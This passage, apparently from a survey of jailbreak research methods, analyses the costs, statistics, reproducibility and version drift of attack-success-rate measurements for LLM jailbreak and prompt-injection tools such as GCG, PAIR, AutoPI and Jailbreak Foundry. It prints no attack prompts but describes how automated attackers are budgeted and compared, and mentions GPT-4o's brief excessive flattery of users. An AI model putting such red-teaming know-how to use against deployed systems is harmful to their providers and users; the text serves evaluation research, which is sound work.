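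API fees depend on tokens, whereas a rented GPU costs the same per hour whether it is busy or idle. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports both the time GPUs spent working and the time they were assigned to the run. The paper's system, AutoPI, also tests for prompt injection, and in the main experiment one open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B, served as attacker, target and judge. The full run generated 147 million tokens. That is 51 GPU-hours of work at 800 tokens per second, which the paper takes as typical of a busy server, but the run occupied about 96 GPU-hours.

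AutoPI doesn't convert its GPU hours into dollars, but hourly rates are available from two papers in other fields. The GPU costs in *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) imply $2.50, and *AnnoCaseLaw* (2025) uses $4.41 for an H100. At those rates, 51 hours would cost $128 to $225, and 96 hours $240 to $423. These estimates are rough because AutoPI ran on other types of GPU. Buying 147 million output tokens would cost $1,470 at the worked example's $10 per million, or $176 at MiniMax-M2.7's $1.20, before any charge for input. A cheap hosted model can therefore compete on cost with a team's own servers.

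How fully a team uses its GPUs may affect the cost per token more than who owns them. *Agent-as-a-Router* measured $0.054 per million tokens for a model on its own H100. In *DrugTargetWorld*, five self-hosted models cost $0.62 to $1.10 per million tokens, input and output together, compared with $1.38 for the commercial Claude Haiku 4.5. The models and tasks differ, but a group that runs occasional tests should not expect the lowest figure.

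Comparing dollar costs with GPU-hours requires an explicit hourly rate. Gautam and colleagues describe AutoRISE as two orders of magnitude cheaper than earlier approaches, some of which train an attacker for hundreds to thousands of GPU-hours. At $2.50 an hour, 1,000 GPU-hours cost $2,500, about 22 times the $116 they report for both runs. At that rate, AutoRISE would be a hundred times cheaper only than an approach that used more than 4,600 GPU-hours.

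### Why success rates need equal budgets

Chouldechova and colleagues objected to a comparison in which one method had 392 tries per request and the other had one. Promptfoo, a company that makes red-teaming software, summarizes their argument in *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* and adds that two methods with the same ASR can differ in cost if only one stops at its first success. It recommends reporting the number of tries allowed, the median and 95th percentile of tries to success, and the cost per success.

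The same number of tries can cost far more with one jailbreak method than with another. Suppose method A costs 1 cent per try and succeeds 2% of the time, while method B costs 10 cents and succeeds 10% of the time. With ten independent tries per request, A succeeds on 18% of requests and B on 65%. With a dollar per request, A gets 100 tries and succeeds on 87%, while B still gets ten and stays at 65%. Which method is better depends on whether the limit is money or the number of tries the target model's provider would tolerate.

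Damianakis and Psounis made this adjustment on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, by giving each rival method the same amount of computation as AutoPI's full strategy had used. One AutoPI attempt took 0.6 GPU-seconds, while a PIMiner attempt took 14.4, because PIMiner's attacker reads a long strategy library and the record of the previous attempt. The same budget therefore allowed up to 529 attempts per test case with AutoPI but only about 32 with PIMiner. AutoPI's full strategy succeeded on 43% of cases and PIMiner on 57%. A different AutoPI strategy reached 68% with three quarters of the budget.

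Climbing the Hill (CtH), an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, had the highest rate, 84%, with 41 attempts. Damianakis and Psounis count a share of its training against its budget, and they estimate the training at 78 GPU-hours because the CtH paper gives no figure. Without that share, 100 attempts would have fitted the budget. The more often a team uses a trained attacker, the smaller the share of training each use carries, and a team that uses it only once has to count all of the training.

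Limits on time and money can also weaken the baselines that a new system is compared with. Gautam and colleagues compared AutoRISE with AutoDAN-Turbo-R, which normally refines each prompt for up to 150 rounds. They allowed it only two, because two rounds took about five hours per target for 100 prompts and the full setting would have taken up to 75 times as long. On the five models that AutoRISE had not seen during its search, the shortened baseline averaged 14% and AutoRISE's first prompt set averaged 40%. The comparison doesn't show how well AutoDAN-Turbo-R would do at its normal setting, although Gautam and colleagues call the results directly comparable because the same judges scored both.

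### Who is priced out

The API bills in the table run from about $3 to $150, which most university groups can afford. Cost becomes a barrier when a study combines many methods, targets and repetitions, or trains its own attacker. Damianakis and Psounis left out the strongest commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because running four attackers with hundreds of attempts per test case would have exceeded their budget. They tested only one commercial model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and used 97 cases instead of 949. They set no equal-cost budgets for that model because their cost figures for it exclude API fees.

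Cost affects the most informative tests first. Attacks on a well-defended target use up nearly the whole query budget, and they succeed so rarely that a study needs many cases to measure their success rate. In the Haiku tests, each attacker succeeded on only four to six cases, too few to rank the attackers with any confidence.

Methods that need large clusters exclude far more people. The Rainbow Teaming researchers had access to between 128 and 256 A100 GPUs. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, 128 of them would cost $7,680 a day. Wang and colleagues say that GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker for prompt injection, needed computing power comparable to a full reinforcement-learning stage in training a leading model. Outside researchers can't match that computing power, so they may report a lower success rate than the developer finds on the same target.

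Some studies are small even though a larger one would have been cheap. AMT-X used one request per category, and its results for single targets varied between runs. Its attack succeeded against GPT-5.2 on all seven requests in one run and on six in another that allowed the attack to go further. Five repetitions of all 42 attacks would have cost about $14 in attacker and target fees.

Rerunning a study after a model changes or disappears can cost more than the original study. If the change affects the attacker or the in-loop judge, the old results for all ten targets in the worked example can't be compared directly with new ones, and the team has to repeat all fifty runs. To separate the effect of the new attacker or judge from changes in the targets, the team would also need to run the old and new versions side by side, if the old one is still available. This would roughly double the bill.

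New models can also cost more to test. If a target's defences improve from Vicuna's level to Llama-2's, the average search grows from 34 queries to 88. Moving a role from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 doubles the price per million tokens, from $2.50 to $5 for input and from $15 to $30 for output. Together, these changes would multiply that role's bill by about five. Reusing stored prompts is much cheaper, at $1 to $3 per additional target for AutoRISE, but those prompts don't adapt to the new model.

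## Attempts to reproduce published results

Even if none of the models has changed, rerunning a jailbreak test rarely gives exactly the same attack success rate (ASR). Some of the difference is chance. For n requests and a true success rate p, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If an attack succeeds half the time, a success rate measured on 100 requests has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so its 95% interval extends about 10 points either way. The interval for the difference between two independent runs of that size extends about 14 points either way, because both runs have this error. A second team that gets 40% where a paper reported 50% has therefore not shown that anything is wrong with the paper. At a success rate of 90%, the two margins are about 6 and 8 points.

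This calculation assumes that each run draws new requests. Two runs on the same 100 requests usually agree more closely, because some requests nearly always succeed and others nearly always fail. If request i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the variance between runs is Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n², which cannot exceed p(1 − p)/n. If 50 requests always succeeded and 50 always failed, every run would give exactly 50%. So the 14 points are an upper limit for reruns of the same test, and a fair guide for two studies that choose their own requests.

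Beyer and colleagues applied this kind of check to a study that presented OpenAI's o1 as safer than existing models and less prone to refusing harmless requests. They estimated from its chart that o1 withstood 274 of 313 jailbreak requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet withstood 247, a difference that two equally safe models would produce by chance only about 0.4% of the time. On harmless requests the models scored 232 and 222 out of 250, not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.12). The safety result also depended on the judge. When people checked the answers, the two models withstood 92% and 90% of the jailbreak requests, and the difference was no longer significant. Beyer and colleagues accept the study's overall conclusion, but only because its team also had larger internal test sets.

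### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

Even at temperature zero, the probabilities that a model computes for each token can vary slightly between runs of the same prompt. Graphics processors round their results, so a sum can depend slightly on the order in which they add the numbers. That order can change with the hardware and with the batch size (the number of requests processed together). If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, which can change the rest of the answer. A team with its own copy of a model can fix the hardware and the batch size, but a commercial provider's customers normally can't, because the server also handles other people's requests.

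Some software makes the problem much worse than rounding would. *AdversariaLLM* (Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a toolbox for jailbreak tests on open-weight models, reports that widely used software often gave different answers when it processed prompts of unequal length together instead of one at a time. For Llama 3.1 8B, only 19% of the 256-token answers matched. The toolbox's own code raised this to 71%.

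The exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The appendix to *AdversariaLLM* reports that, for the same model, answers matched the one-at-a-time version for an average of 7.5 tokens with the standard code and 53 with the new code. These averages can't come from the same runs as the percentages, because complete matches on 19% of 256-token answers would alone bring the average to 49. The new code also did slightly worse than the standard code on one of the six models tested.

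The date a script runs can affect an attempt to reproduce a result. Some chat templates (the fixed text that software wraps around a conversation) insert the current date, so the same script sends the model a different input each day.

A model's responses can vary in wording without changing the attack success rate (ASR), because a reworded refusal still counts as a refusal. Chao and colleagues found a difference of at most 1 to 3 points between hosted and local copies of Vicuna, well below the chance variation between two samples of requests. This result is only a rough guide to commercial APIs because it comes from one open-weight model, with the same weights in both places.

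A feedback-driven search can amplify small differences in the target model's answers, because the attacker model responds to each answer. Chao and colleagues also ran PAIR's attacker at temperature one, so its prompts would vary between runs even if the target always gave identical answers. Reusing stored prompts removes this variation.

### Thirty attacks rebuilt from papers

Fang and colleagues tried to reproduce published results on a much larger scale. In their system, Jailbreak Foundry, one AI agent reads a paper and writes a detailed specification of the attack. A second agent turns the specification into a program. A third compares the program with the specification line by line, without running anything, and sends the program back if a step is missing or altered. After a limited number of rounds, the program has to complete a short trial run. They then test it with the paper's requests,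 target, settings and judge, as far as possible, and compare the ASR with the published one.

The agents could consult the original researchers' code for 22 of the 30 attacks and had only the paper for the other eight. Building a working program took 28 minutes on average.

In the version dated July 20, 2026, the mean gap between reproduced and reported ASR is +0.26 points. The mean absolute gap is 5.7 points, and individual gaps range from −16 to +20 points. Of the 30 results, 18 are within 5 points of the published figure, six are between 5 and 10 points away, and six are more than 10 points away.

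That version still contains arithmetic errors. For three attacks (QueryAttack, RTS-Attack and TrojFill), the printed gap does not equal the reproduced rate minus the reported rate. TrojFill's reported rate is 97.0% and its reproduced rate is 87.5%, a gap of −9.5 points, but the table lists −6.3. Recalculating the gaps from the rates gives the same mean of +0.26 but a mean absolute gap of 5.9, so the errors make little difference overall.

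Chance could explain much of the 5.9-point difference. If every rate came from a separate sample of 100 requests, two equivalent programs would differ by about 3.4 points on average at the success rates in these papers. With 50 requests, they would differ by about 4.9. Many of the reproductions probably used 50, because 17 of the 20 whole-number rates are even and a sample of 50 can produce only even percentages. The expected differences would be smaller if both teams used the same requests, or if the original study used a larger sample.

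Small samples also make it hard to notice a faulty reproduction. At a success rate of 85%, two runs of 50 requests can differ by 14 points and still fall within the 95% interval, so a reproduction that scored 10 points too low because of a coding mistake would often look successful.

### Why the mean gap is so close to zero

Large errors can cancel out and leave a mean near zero. Here, 14 attacks did better than reported, 14 did worse and two matched exactly. The four largest overshoots total 64 points, enough to offset most of the shortfalls.

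Fang and colleagues also treated scores that were too low differently from scores that were too high. If a program's ASR was more than 10 points below the published figure, another AI agent, Claude Code, looked for mistakes and repaired the program. The team then tested it again and kept the new version unless it scored lower. They made no such check when a program scored 10 or 20 points too high. This raises the mean even if the repairs do nothing, because the team retests programs that scored badly by chance and keeps the better result.

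Six attacks went through this repair. Their mean gap was −16.2 points before it. Afterwards, the gap was −7.6 according to the text, or −5.7 according to the main table. Without the repairs, the mean gap for all 30 attacks would have been about −1.5 or −1.8, depending on which figure is used, instead of +0.26. That is still small, so the repairs don't overturn the result, but they do explain why the reported gap is so close to zero.

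Some overshoots come from changes to the attack. SATA-MLM has the largest, at +20 points, which Fang and colleagues attribute partly to stronger retries in their version. The retries may make their program a better attack than the original, but they also make it a less faithful copy. A matching ASR doesn't prove that a copy is faithful either. GTA scored 100% in both the paper and the reproduction, but two rather different programs could both reach that maximum.

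Fang and colleagues therefore compared some of the programs with the originals. They tried the original and rebuilt versions of one attack on three requests, and both versions succeeded and failed on the same ones. A manual review of four attacks found only minor departures from the originals, with scores from 12 to 16 out of 16. In their slides for the ICML 2026 conference, they describe these as targeted checks, not an exhaustive proof for all 30 programs.

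The manual review also found that one attack, ABJ, relies on a helper model whose original default came from a provider that was no longer available. The rebuilt version uses GPT-4o-mini. Its ASR was 4.9 points higher than reported, but nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the new helper.

For the three attacks where GPT-4o replaced human judges, the gaps were −6.0, +2.0 and −4.2 points. These gaps may reflect differences between the programs, between GPT-4o and the original judges, or both. In the o1 example above, switching from an automated judge to human judges changed one model's score by 4.5 points and the other's by 11, so a change of judge could easily create or hide gaps of this size.

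The rebuilding process would be hard to repeat exactly without the three commercial models it relies on. When Fang and colleagues replaced the planner with an open-weight model, GTA's attack success rate fell by 54 points.

### What the original code adds

Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original researchers' code as well, to measure how much the code helped. The code raised the mean attack success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%. The published mean was 77.0%.

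The code therefore made the attacks stronger, but on average the results went from below the published figures to about as far above them. This is clearer in the individual attacks. The paper-only rates in the table are the rates in Fang and colleagues' main results minus the gains they list.

| Attack | Reported ASR | Rebuilt from paper only | Rebuilt with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
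| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% |
| GTA | 100.0% | 51.4% | 100.0% |

The columns average 66.3% and 87.1%, slightly different from the published means, and the listed gains average 20.8 points instead of the stated 19.8. These discrepancies are too small to affect the pattern. For four of the five attacks, the version built without the code came closer to the reported ASR. The exception is GTA, for which working from the paper alone recovered only about half of the success rate.

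GTA is a complex multi-turn attack with a lot of supporting code, whereas EquaCode relies mainly on a template that the paper can print in full. Fang and colleagues conclude that the code mostly supplies small details that papers leave out, such as default values, retries and the exact format of messages. This fits the results, but the five attacks are not representative. The team chose them partly because they had exceeded their published figures by the most in the main results, so the versions built with code were bound to exceed those figures.

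Across all 30 reproductions, the eight attacks without available code averaged 4.5 points below the published ASR, and the 22 with code averaged 2.0 points above it. The mean absolute gap was 5.2 points without code and 6.2 with it. Missing code seems to make a rebuilt attack somewhat weaker, but the reproductions without code were no further from the published figures on average. However, the two groups contain different attacks, and those without code may have been easier to describe in a paper.

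### Errors that open weights don't prevent

Large discrepancies also occur with models that anyone can download. GCG succeeded on 3% of requests against Llama-2-7B in JailbreakBench, but on 91% when Beyer and colleagues ran it against the same model. Chao and colleagues suspected that harder requests and a stricter judge made their JailbreakBench results for GCG lower than earlier ones. Beyer and colleagues used different requests and a different judge again, and they counted a request as broken if any prompt found during the attack worked, instead of testing only the last one. Both figures may be correct, but another team could not reproduce either from the description "GCG on Llama-2" alone.

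Omitting a single token can also change the results substantially. Llama-2 begins each answer with a whitespace token, which researchers have to add by hand to the text that GCG optimises towards. When Beyer and colleagues left it out, the attack success rate on 100 requests fell from 91% to 63%, a drop far too large to be chance. The mistake is easy to miss because the token doesn't appear in the printed answer.

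The 14-point range they got from reasonable setups of GCG against Llama-3.1-8B is less conclusive. Five equivalent setups, each tested on its own sample of 100 requests, would typically differ by about 10 points from lowest to highest by chance alone. The five setups they tested all used the same requests, which should reduce the chance variation, but some of the range may still be due to chance. The fall from 77% to 47% when they left out the system prompt is too large to explain that way.

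*AdversariaLLM* identifies similar faults in widely used tools, including incorrect chat templates. Correcting how the tools handle tokens raised GCG's success rate by up to 28 points on Llama-2-7B. This probably does not independently confirm the whitespace result, because the two papers share several researchers and use the same attack and model, with requests from the same benchmark.

Another fault makes attacks look stronger than they are. GCG searches through token sequences, and some of those it finds could never result from typed text. They may break the model in the laboratory, but nobody could send them through a normal chat interface. The filter in *AdversariaLLM* rejected 56.4% of 750,000 candidate prompts, while an existing tool rejected 54.7%. The extra rejections are few, but they occurred in 94% of the runs.

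Beyer and colleagues found studies that used as few as 40 requests, and the papers often explain poorly, or not at all, how those requests were selected. Another team then can't compare its method with the published result and has to rerun all the earlier methods on its own selection. Using a small selection saves the first team some computing time but increases the total across the field.

Beyer and colleagues used two common open-weight judges to score about 5.3 million answers from ten attacks on 25 models. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25 percentage points for particular attacks and by up to 24 points across models. Another team could download either judge and repeat its scores, but couldn't reproduce the results of a paper that doesn't name its judge. They recommend using several judges and having people check about 100 answers whenever a study introduces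 a new attack or defence.

### Missing details or commercial models?

None of these studies can show exactly how much of the irreproducibility comes from missing details and how much from the use of commercial models. All 30 targets in Jailbreak Foundry's reproductions were commercial, so there is no open-weight group for comparison. A direct test would rebuild the same attacks with and without the original code, run them on both commercial and open-weight models, and repeat each run several times.

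The available measurements suggest that missing code and settings matter more than API variation while the original models are still available. Access to the code changed the ASR by 5 to 49 points in the five attacks tested, and the system prompt and the whitespace token each changed it by about 30. Hosting changed it by 1 to 3 points in the only direct measurement. Chance and known changes to the programs could also account for most of the gaps in the reproductions on commercial targets, leaving little to attribute to API variation.

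Commercial models make the remaining gaps harder to explain. Beyer and colleagues could trace a 28-point difference to one token because they could inspect all of Llama-2's input and output. Fang and colleagues had no such access when they investigated ISA, the attack with the 16-point shortfall. Their version's logic already matched the original code, and the repair didn't help. They suspect message formatting, default limits on answer length, the judge's instructions or the provider's own behaviour, but could not establish which was responsible.

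## What happens when a commercial model changes or is withdrawn

A provider can change the result of a jailbreak test in four ways, even when the test's code stays the same. Fang and colleagues suspected a change of this kind when they could not explain the 16-point shortfall in their copy of ISA.

| Event | What the provider changes | What the researcher sees | Can the old test still run? |
|---|---|---|---|
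| An alias moves | the snapshot behind the name | the same name, sometimes a changelog entry | yes, while the old snapshot is on offer |
| Serving changes | hardware, software, numerical precision or default settings | the same name | no |
| Filters change | classifiers, routing or hidden instructions around the model | the same name, perhaps more refusals | no |
| The model retires | access to the model | an error message | no |

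Version drift is a change in behaviour behind a name that a study treats as one model. A provider can cause it by pointing an alias to a different version, changing how the model is served, or changing the filters. Once the provider retires the model, researchers cannot take any more measurements. Naming a dated snapshot in the code protects them only against a change in where the alias points.

Any of these events can affect the attacker or the judge as well as the target. If the judge's alias switches to a new model version, the scores of every target in the study may shift at once. Such a shift suggests that the judge has changed, because competing companies are unlikely to change their safeguards on the same day.

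### Comparing two snapshots

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. OpenAI still offered both snapshots, so the team could call them by date. The comparison shows what happens to users when an undated model name switches from one snapshot to the next. It is not evidence that a dated snapshot itself changed without notice, although people sometimes cite it that way.

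In one task, the models had to reason step by step and then say whether a number was prime. The test used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The detailed results support the view that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but its mathematical ability had not declined. The June snapshot called 98.7% of the numbers composite, based on adding the two shares that Chen and colleagues give (they print the sum as 99.7%). It classified 99.8% of the composite numbers correctly but only 2.4% of the primes, so its overall score depended heavily on the mix of primes and composites in the test.

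The June snapshot had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. Without that instruction, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, a drop of 9 points instead of 33. Most of the original drop therefore came from a change in how the model responded to that instruction.

If a stored jailbreak prompt stops working on a new snapshot, the model may have better safeguards, or it may just respond differently to the way the prompt is written. Chen and colleagues found GPT-4 less willing to answer sensitive questions in June, which would lower an attack success rate even without a fix aimed at jailbreaks.

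A new snapshot can also disrupt judging. Both models made more formatting mistakes in June when writing code. If a judge began making such mistakes, the ASR would fall in any program that gives unreadable verdicts the lowest rating.

### How much change is more than noise

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) argues that a drift study needs a null test, in which researchers compare two samples from an unchanged model. The true difference is zero, so any difference they measure is noise. Researchers who find no drift should also state how large a change they could have missed.

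The 2023 study's closest equivalent to a null test checked how often a model gave a different answer when asked the same question again. Kaplan cites rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. On a task that involved counting certain numbers in an interval, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June. The repeat rates may come from other tasks, but ordinary variation is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

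Kaplan tested the method on two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. He trained them on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful, so that he knew how strong a change to expect. The harmful advice made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. But an earlier version of the test had shown no change, because it combined seven kinds of behaviour in a single score and the drift was concentrated in a few of them. A jailbreak study that reports only an overall attack success rate could miss a change in the same way, for example if a new filter affects only requests about malware.

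When Qwen reasoned before answering, its answers barely changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. The weights were the same in both tests, so the results of a safety test depend partly on how much the model reasons. A provider could therefore change a target's ASR by changing the default amount of reasoning, without retraining the model. However, Kaplan produced the drift himself and did not test a provider's update.

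### One alias, two months apart

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested whether ChatGPT encourages delusional thinking in 20-turn conversations where the open-weight model Kimi K2 simulated the user. They tested `gpt-5-chat-latest` through the API in October 2025 and compared the results with a mid-August run by Spiral-Bench, the public benchmark their study builds on. For the comparison, they used the same 14 opening prompts, and GPT-5 graded both sets.

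In August, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing a delusion scored about ten times as high as protective behaviour such as suggesting outside help. In October, protective behaviour scored higher, by a margin that Kirgis and colleagues describe as equally large. Their human graders, who scored only the October conversations, also scored protective behaviour higher, but only 2.6 times as high (5.05 per turn, against 1.95 for harmful behaviour).

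Fourteen conversations per date is a small sample, and the team ran no null test. However, the API version of GPT-4o, `chatgpt-4o-latest`, provides a partial control, and it scored about the same in August and October. If the simulated user or the grader had changed much, GPT-4o's scores would probably have changed too. GPT-5's scores most likely changed because OpenAI changed the model or how it was served.

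Kirgis and colleagues conclude that behaviour can change completely while the model and version stay the same, but the version they tested may well have changed. `gpt-5-chat-latest` is an alias that points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT is using, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in their appendix. Their result is best read as a measure of how much the behaviour behind an alias can change in two months. A jailbreak paper that names such an alias without giving the test dates does not identify which model was tested.

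Some versions exist only briefly. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users excessively, and withdrew the update after a week of complaints. No one who tested ChatGPT during that week could have written up the results before OpenAI withdrew that version.

The study also shows how much the software around a model might affect its behaviour. OpenAI presents the two API names as the models used in ChatGPT, but the API and the chat website gave different results. GPT-4o scored 12.70 per turn for harmful behaviour through the API and 7.40 on the website. Its score for suggesting outside help was 40 times as high on the website as through the API. GPT-5's score for harmful behaviour was slightly higher on the website, at 2.26 compared with 1.95 through the API.

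Kirgis and colleagues could not identify the cause. They list several possibilities, including further training, hidden instructions, safety filters, lower numerical precision and a router that passes sensitive conversations to another model. A provider can adjust most of these without changing the model's weights. A jailbreak test through the API may therefore miss a filter that protects ordinary users, or find a weakness that they never encounter.

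### Opposite results from one dated snapshot

A dated snapshot is supposed to stay the same, unlike an alias, which is meant to point to newer versions over time. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports opposite results from the same snapshot, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, in May and June 2026.

This was not a jailbreak test, but GPT-4o had a role much like that of an in-loop judge. A program chose among eleven ways of instructing a second model, DeepSeek, to answer a question. GPT-4o compared each answer with a standard one, and the program gave more weight to the instructions whose answers won. Liu then measured whether weights learned on one kind of task, A, affected later learning on another kind, B:

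γ = ‖w(A→B) − w(B)‖ / ‖w(B)‖.

Here w(B) is the set of weights learned on B alone, and w(A→B) is the set learned on B after A. A value of 0 means the two sets are identical, and Liu counts anything above 0.5 as a strong effect. In May, eight runs averaged 1.18, ranging from 0.74 to 1.74. In June, eight runs with the same settings all gave exactly 0. Liu says the only plausible explanation is a silent update to the model.

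There are at least two other explanations. Liu called OpenAI through a proxy service, api2d, which could have changed the model it used or returned faulty replies. When Liu tested the same snapshot on June 27 through another service, DMXAPI, the strong effect was back, with averages of 1.25 and 1.01 over five runs each. For an update to explain the earlier results, OpenAI would have to have reversed it within weeks or applied it to only some of its servers. It is also unclear how directly DMXAPI connects to OpenAI. Liu describes a DMXAPI run as a replication on the official API in one passage, but writes in another that no such replication took place.

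A fault in the experiment could also explain the June zeros. The program picks instructions at random, so eight runs in a row with identical weights would be surprising if it was learning normally. The weights may never have changed, for instance because the program couldn't read GPT-4o's verdicts. Liu got a similar result in a separate check with GPT-4o, with perfectly equal weights and an accuracy of zero, and excluded it as a data artefact.

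Liu's statistical test gives p < 0.0001, which shows only that the May and June batches differ. To find out why, someone would have to send the same requests to OpenAI and to the proxy on the same day and keep the raw replies. This would be cheap, since the whole study cost about $44 in API calls.

Unofficial services that resell access to commercial models are a concern in jailbreak research. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined these "shadow APIs", which often serve countries where the official API is unavailable, and found 17 of them in 187 research papers. Among 92 projects from two 2024 conferences that called language models through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. Four of the 17 services have since closed.

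The team tested eight models on each of three services. To check each model's identity, they sent it a set of chosen questions and compared its replies with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 model-service combinations failed the check, and three more passed but gave replies unusually far from the official model's. On two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 gave replies that most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In a trial with known models, the check wrongly flagged 3% of honest services.

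Zhang and colleagues also ran four jailbreak methods on the requests from JailbreakBench. With FlipAttack, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash received an average harmfulness score of 0.90, while all three resellers' versions scored about 0.67. With another method, one reseller's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 and the official model 0.02. A researcher who switched from the official API to a reseller between two tests could mistake the lower Gemini score for an improvement in Google's safeguards.

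None of this proves that api2d served the wrong model. But Liu's case is only weak evidence that OpenAI changed a dated snapshot, because it is a single unexplained reversal that involved several services.

### Fixes that make results unrepeatable

Jailbreak researchers often cause a commercial model to change by reporting a weakness to its provider. Chao and colleagues shared their prompts and results with leading AI companies before publishing JailbreakBench, and the success rate of GCG's stored prompts on OpenAI's models later fell to about 5%.

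That fall was on GPT-3.5, where the original rate was 47%, compared with 4% on GPT-4. A drop of about 42 points on 100 requests is far larger than chance could produce. The benchmark's code uses a dated name for GPT-3.5, `gpt-3.5-turbo-1106`. If the retest used the same name, an alias moving to a newer model can't explain the drop, and OpenAI must have changed something behind the name or in the filters around it. This case is therefore better evidence than Liu's of a change behind a fixed name, though the team inferred the safety patches from the result, without confirmation from OpenAI.

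The researchers also suspect a patch in a second case, where the evidence is weaker. A popular handwritten jailbreak worked on 90% of requests against Vicuna and on none against GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and they suspect OpenAI had patched it because it was popular. But it also failed on every request against Llama-2, and Meta could not have patched weights that had already been downloaded. Ordinary safety training may have been enough to block it on the GPT models too.

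A fix protects everyone who uses the model, and delaying it for the sake of replication would leave them exposed. But it also stops other researchers from studying the weakness in that model. If a second team gets an attack success rate of 5% where the original paper reported 47%, it can't tell whether the provider fixed the weakness or the original result was wrong. Researchers may propose the fix themselves, as Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues did in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) after finding a weakness in the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If a provider adopts such a fix and it works, nobody can repeat the original attack on that provider's models.

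Researchers can reduce the damage to reproducibility by having an independent team repeat the test before they report the weakness. Once the model has changed or been withdrawn, the best available evidence is the stored answers, which record what the model did but can't prove that the prompts would have worked again.

Fixes also distort comparisons between attacks. Suppose an older attack had an ASR of 60% before a fix, and a newer one has an ASR of 40% after it. The newer attack may be stronger, but a ranking by ASR puts it second. JailbreakBench records the evaluation date of each leaderboard entry, so readers can at least see which attacks were tested on the target at about the same time.

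A low success rate for old prompts does not prove that a model is generally safe. Chao and colleagues note that reused prompts give only a lower bound on the success rate that an attack adapted to the new defence could achieve. They report the later figure only for GCG, not for a new run of an adaptive attack such as PAIR.

### When a model is withdrawn

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. This gives researchers time to repeat a finished test, but it doesn't help someone who reads their paper two years later. The promise may not have applied to JailbreakBench's GPT-4 target, `gpt-4-0125-preview`, because it was a preview model.

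Preview models can be released and withdrawn while a study is still under way. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful topics. During the test's design, Google twice changed the Gemini models available through its Vertex AI service, deprecating earlier versions as it released new ones. The team managed to test three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, dated March 25, May 6 and June 17, 2025.

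The three versions came out within twelve weeks but clearly differed in safety. The May version very often tried to persuade on extreme topics, contrary to Google's policy. The June version did this much less often. The team used the same older set of topics for all three, so the topics can't explain the difference. A paper that had tested only the May version and called it "Gemini 2.5 Pro" would have misled readers about the model that most people went on to use.

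The effect of retiring a model depends on whether it was the target, the attacker or the judge. If the target is retired, researchers can't test new attacks on it, but they can still score its stored answers with a new judge. If the attacker is retired, they can reuse its stored prompts but can't use it to write new ones for a new target. If the judge is retired, its scores for old answers can't be compared with any new results. GPT-4 was the original judge for 12 of the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt, so its retirement would affect many papers at once.

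Teams can best prepare during the notice period, because the old and new models are both available then. They can run the two side by side, repeat the old model's test as a null test, and measure how much each replacement changes the result.

### Working out which model caused a fall

In a hypothetical example, a test gave an attack success rate of 60% last year, and the same code gives 45% today. The providers have since replaced the models used as attacker, target and judge. The team still has last year's prompts and answers, so it can replace one model at a time and see how the rate changes.

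| Prompts | Target | Judge | ASR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | old | 60% | |
| old | old | new | 54% | −6 (judge) |
| old | new | new | 40% | −14 (target) |
| new | new | new | 45% | +5 (attacker) |

The team gets the 54% by giving last year's answers to the new judge, without calling the attacker or the target. It then sends last year's prompts to the new target and gets 40%. Finally, it lets the new attacker write new prompts, which raises the rate to 45%. Together, these changes account for the 15-point fall from 60% to 45%. Someone who saw only those two rates might attribute the whole fall to better safeguards, although 6 points come from a stricter judge.

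The measured effects can depend on the order in which the models are replaced. Suppose the team had tried the new target first, with the old judge still in place, and got 44%. The target effect would be −16 points, and switching to the new judge would lower the rate from 44% to 40%, an effect of −4 points instead of −6. This could happen if the new judge is stricter mainly about half-compliant answers and the new target gives fewer of them. Both orders are valid, so with results for all eight combinations of old and new models, the team could average each effect over the six possible orders.

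After the old models are withdrawn, researchers can usually follow only the order in the table, because they can no longer send new prompts to the old target or new answers to the old judge. That order still requires stored prompts and answers.

The attacker effect needs particular care in a feedback-driven search, because the old prompts were written in response to the old target and some of them may fail on the new target only because they no longer fit it. New prompts recover part of that loss even if the new attacker is no better than the old one. To separate the effect of refitting the prompts from the effect of changing the attacker, the team needs an attacker that has not changed, such as a downloaded one. If the old attacker gets 48% when it writes new prompts for the new target, refitting the prompts adds 8 points, and the new attacker is 3 points worse than the old one.

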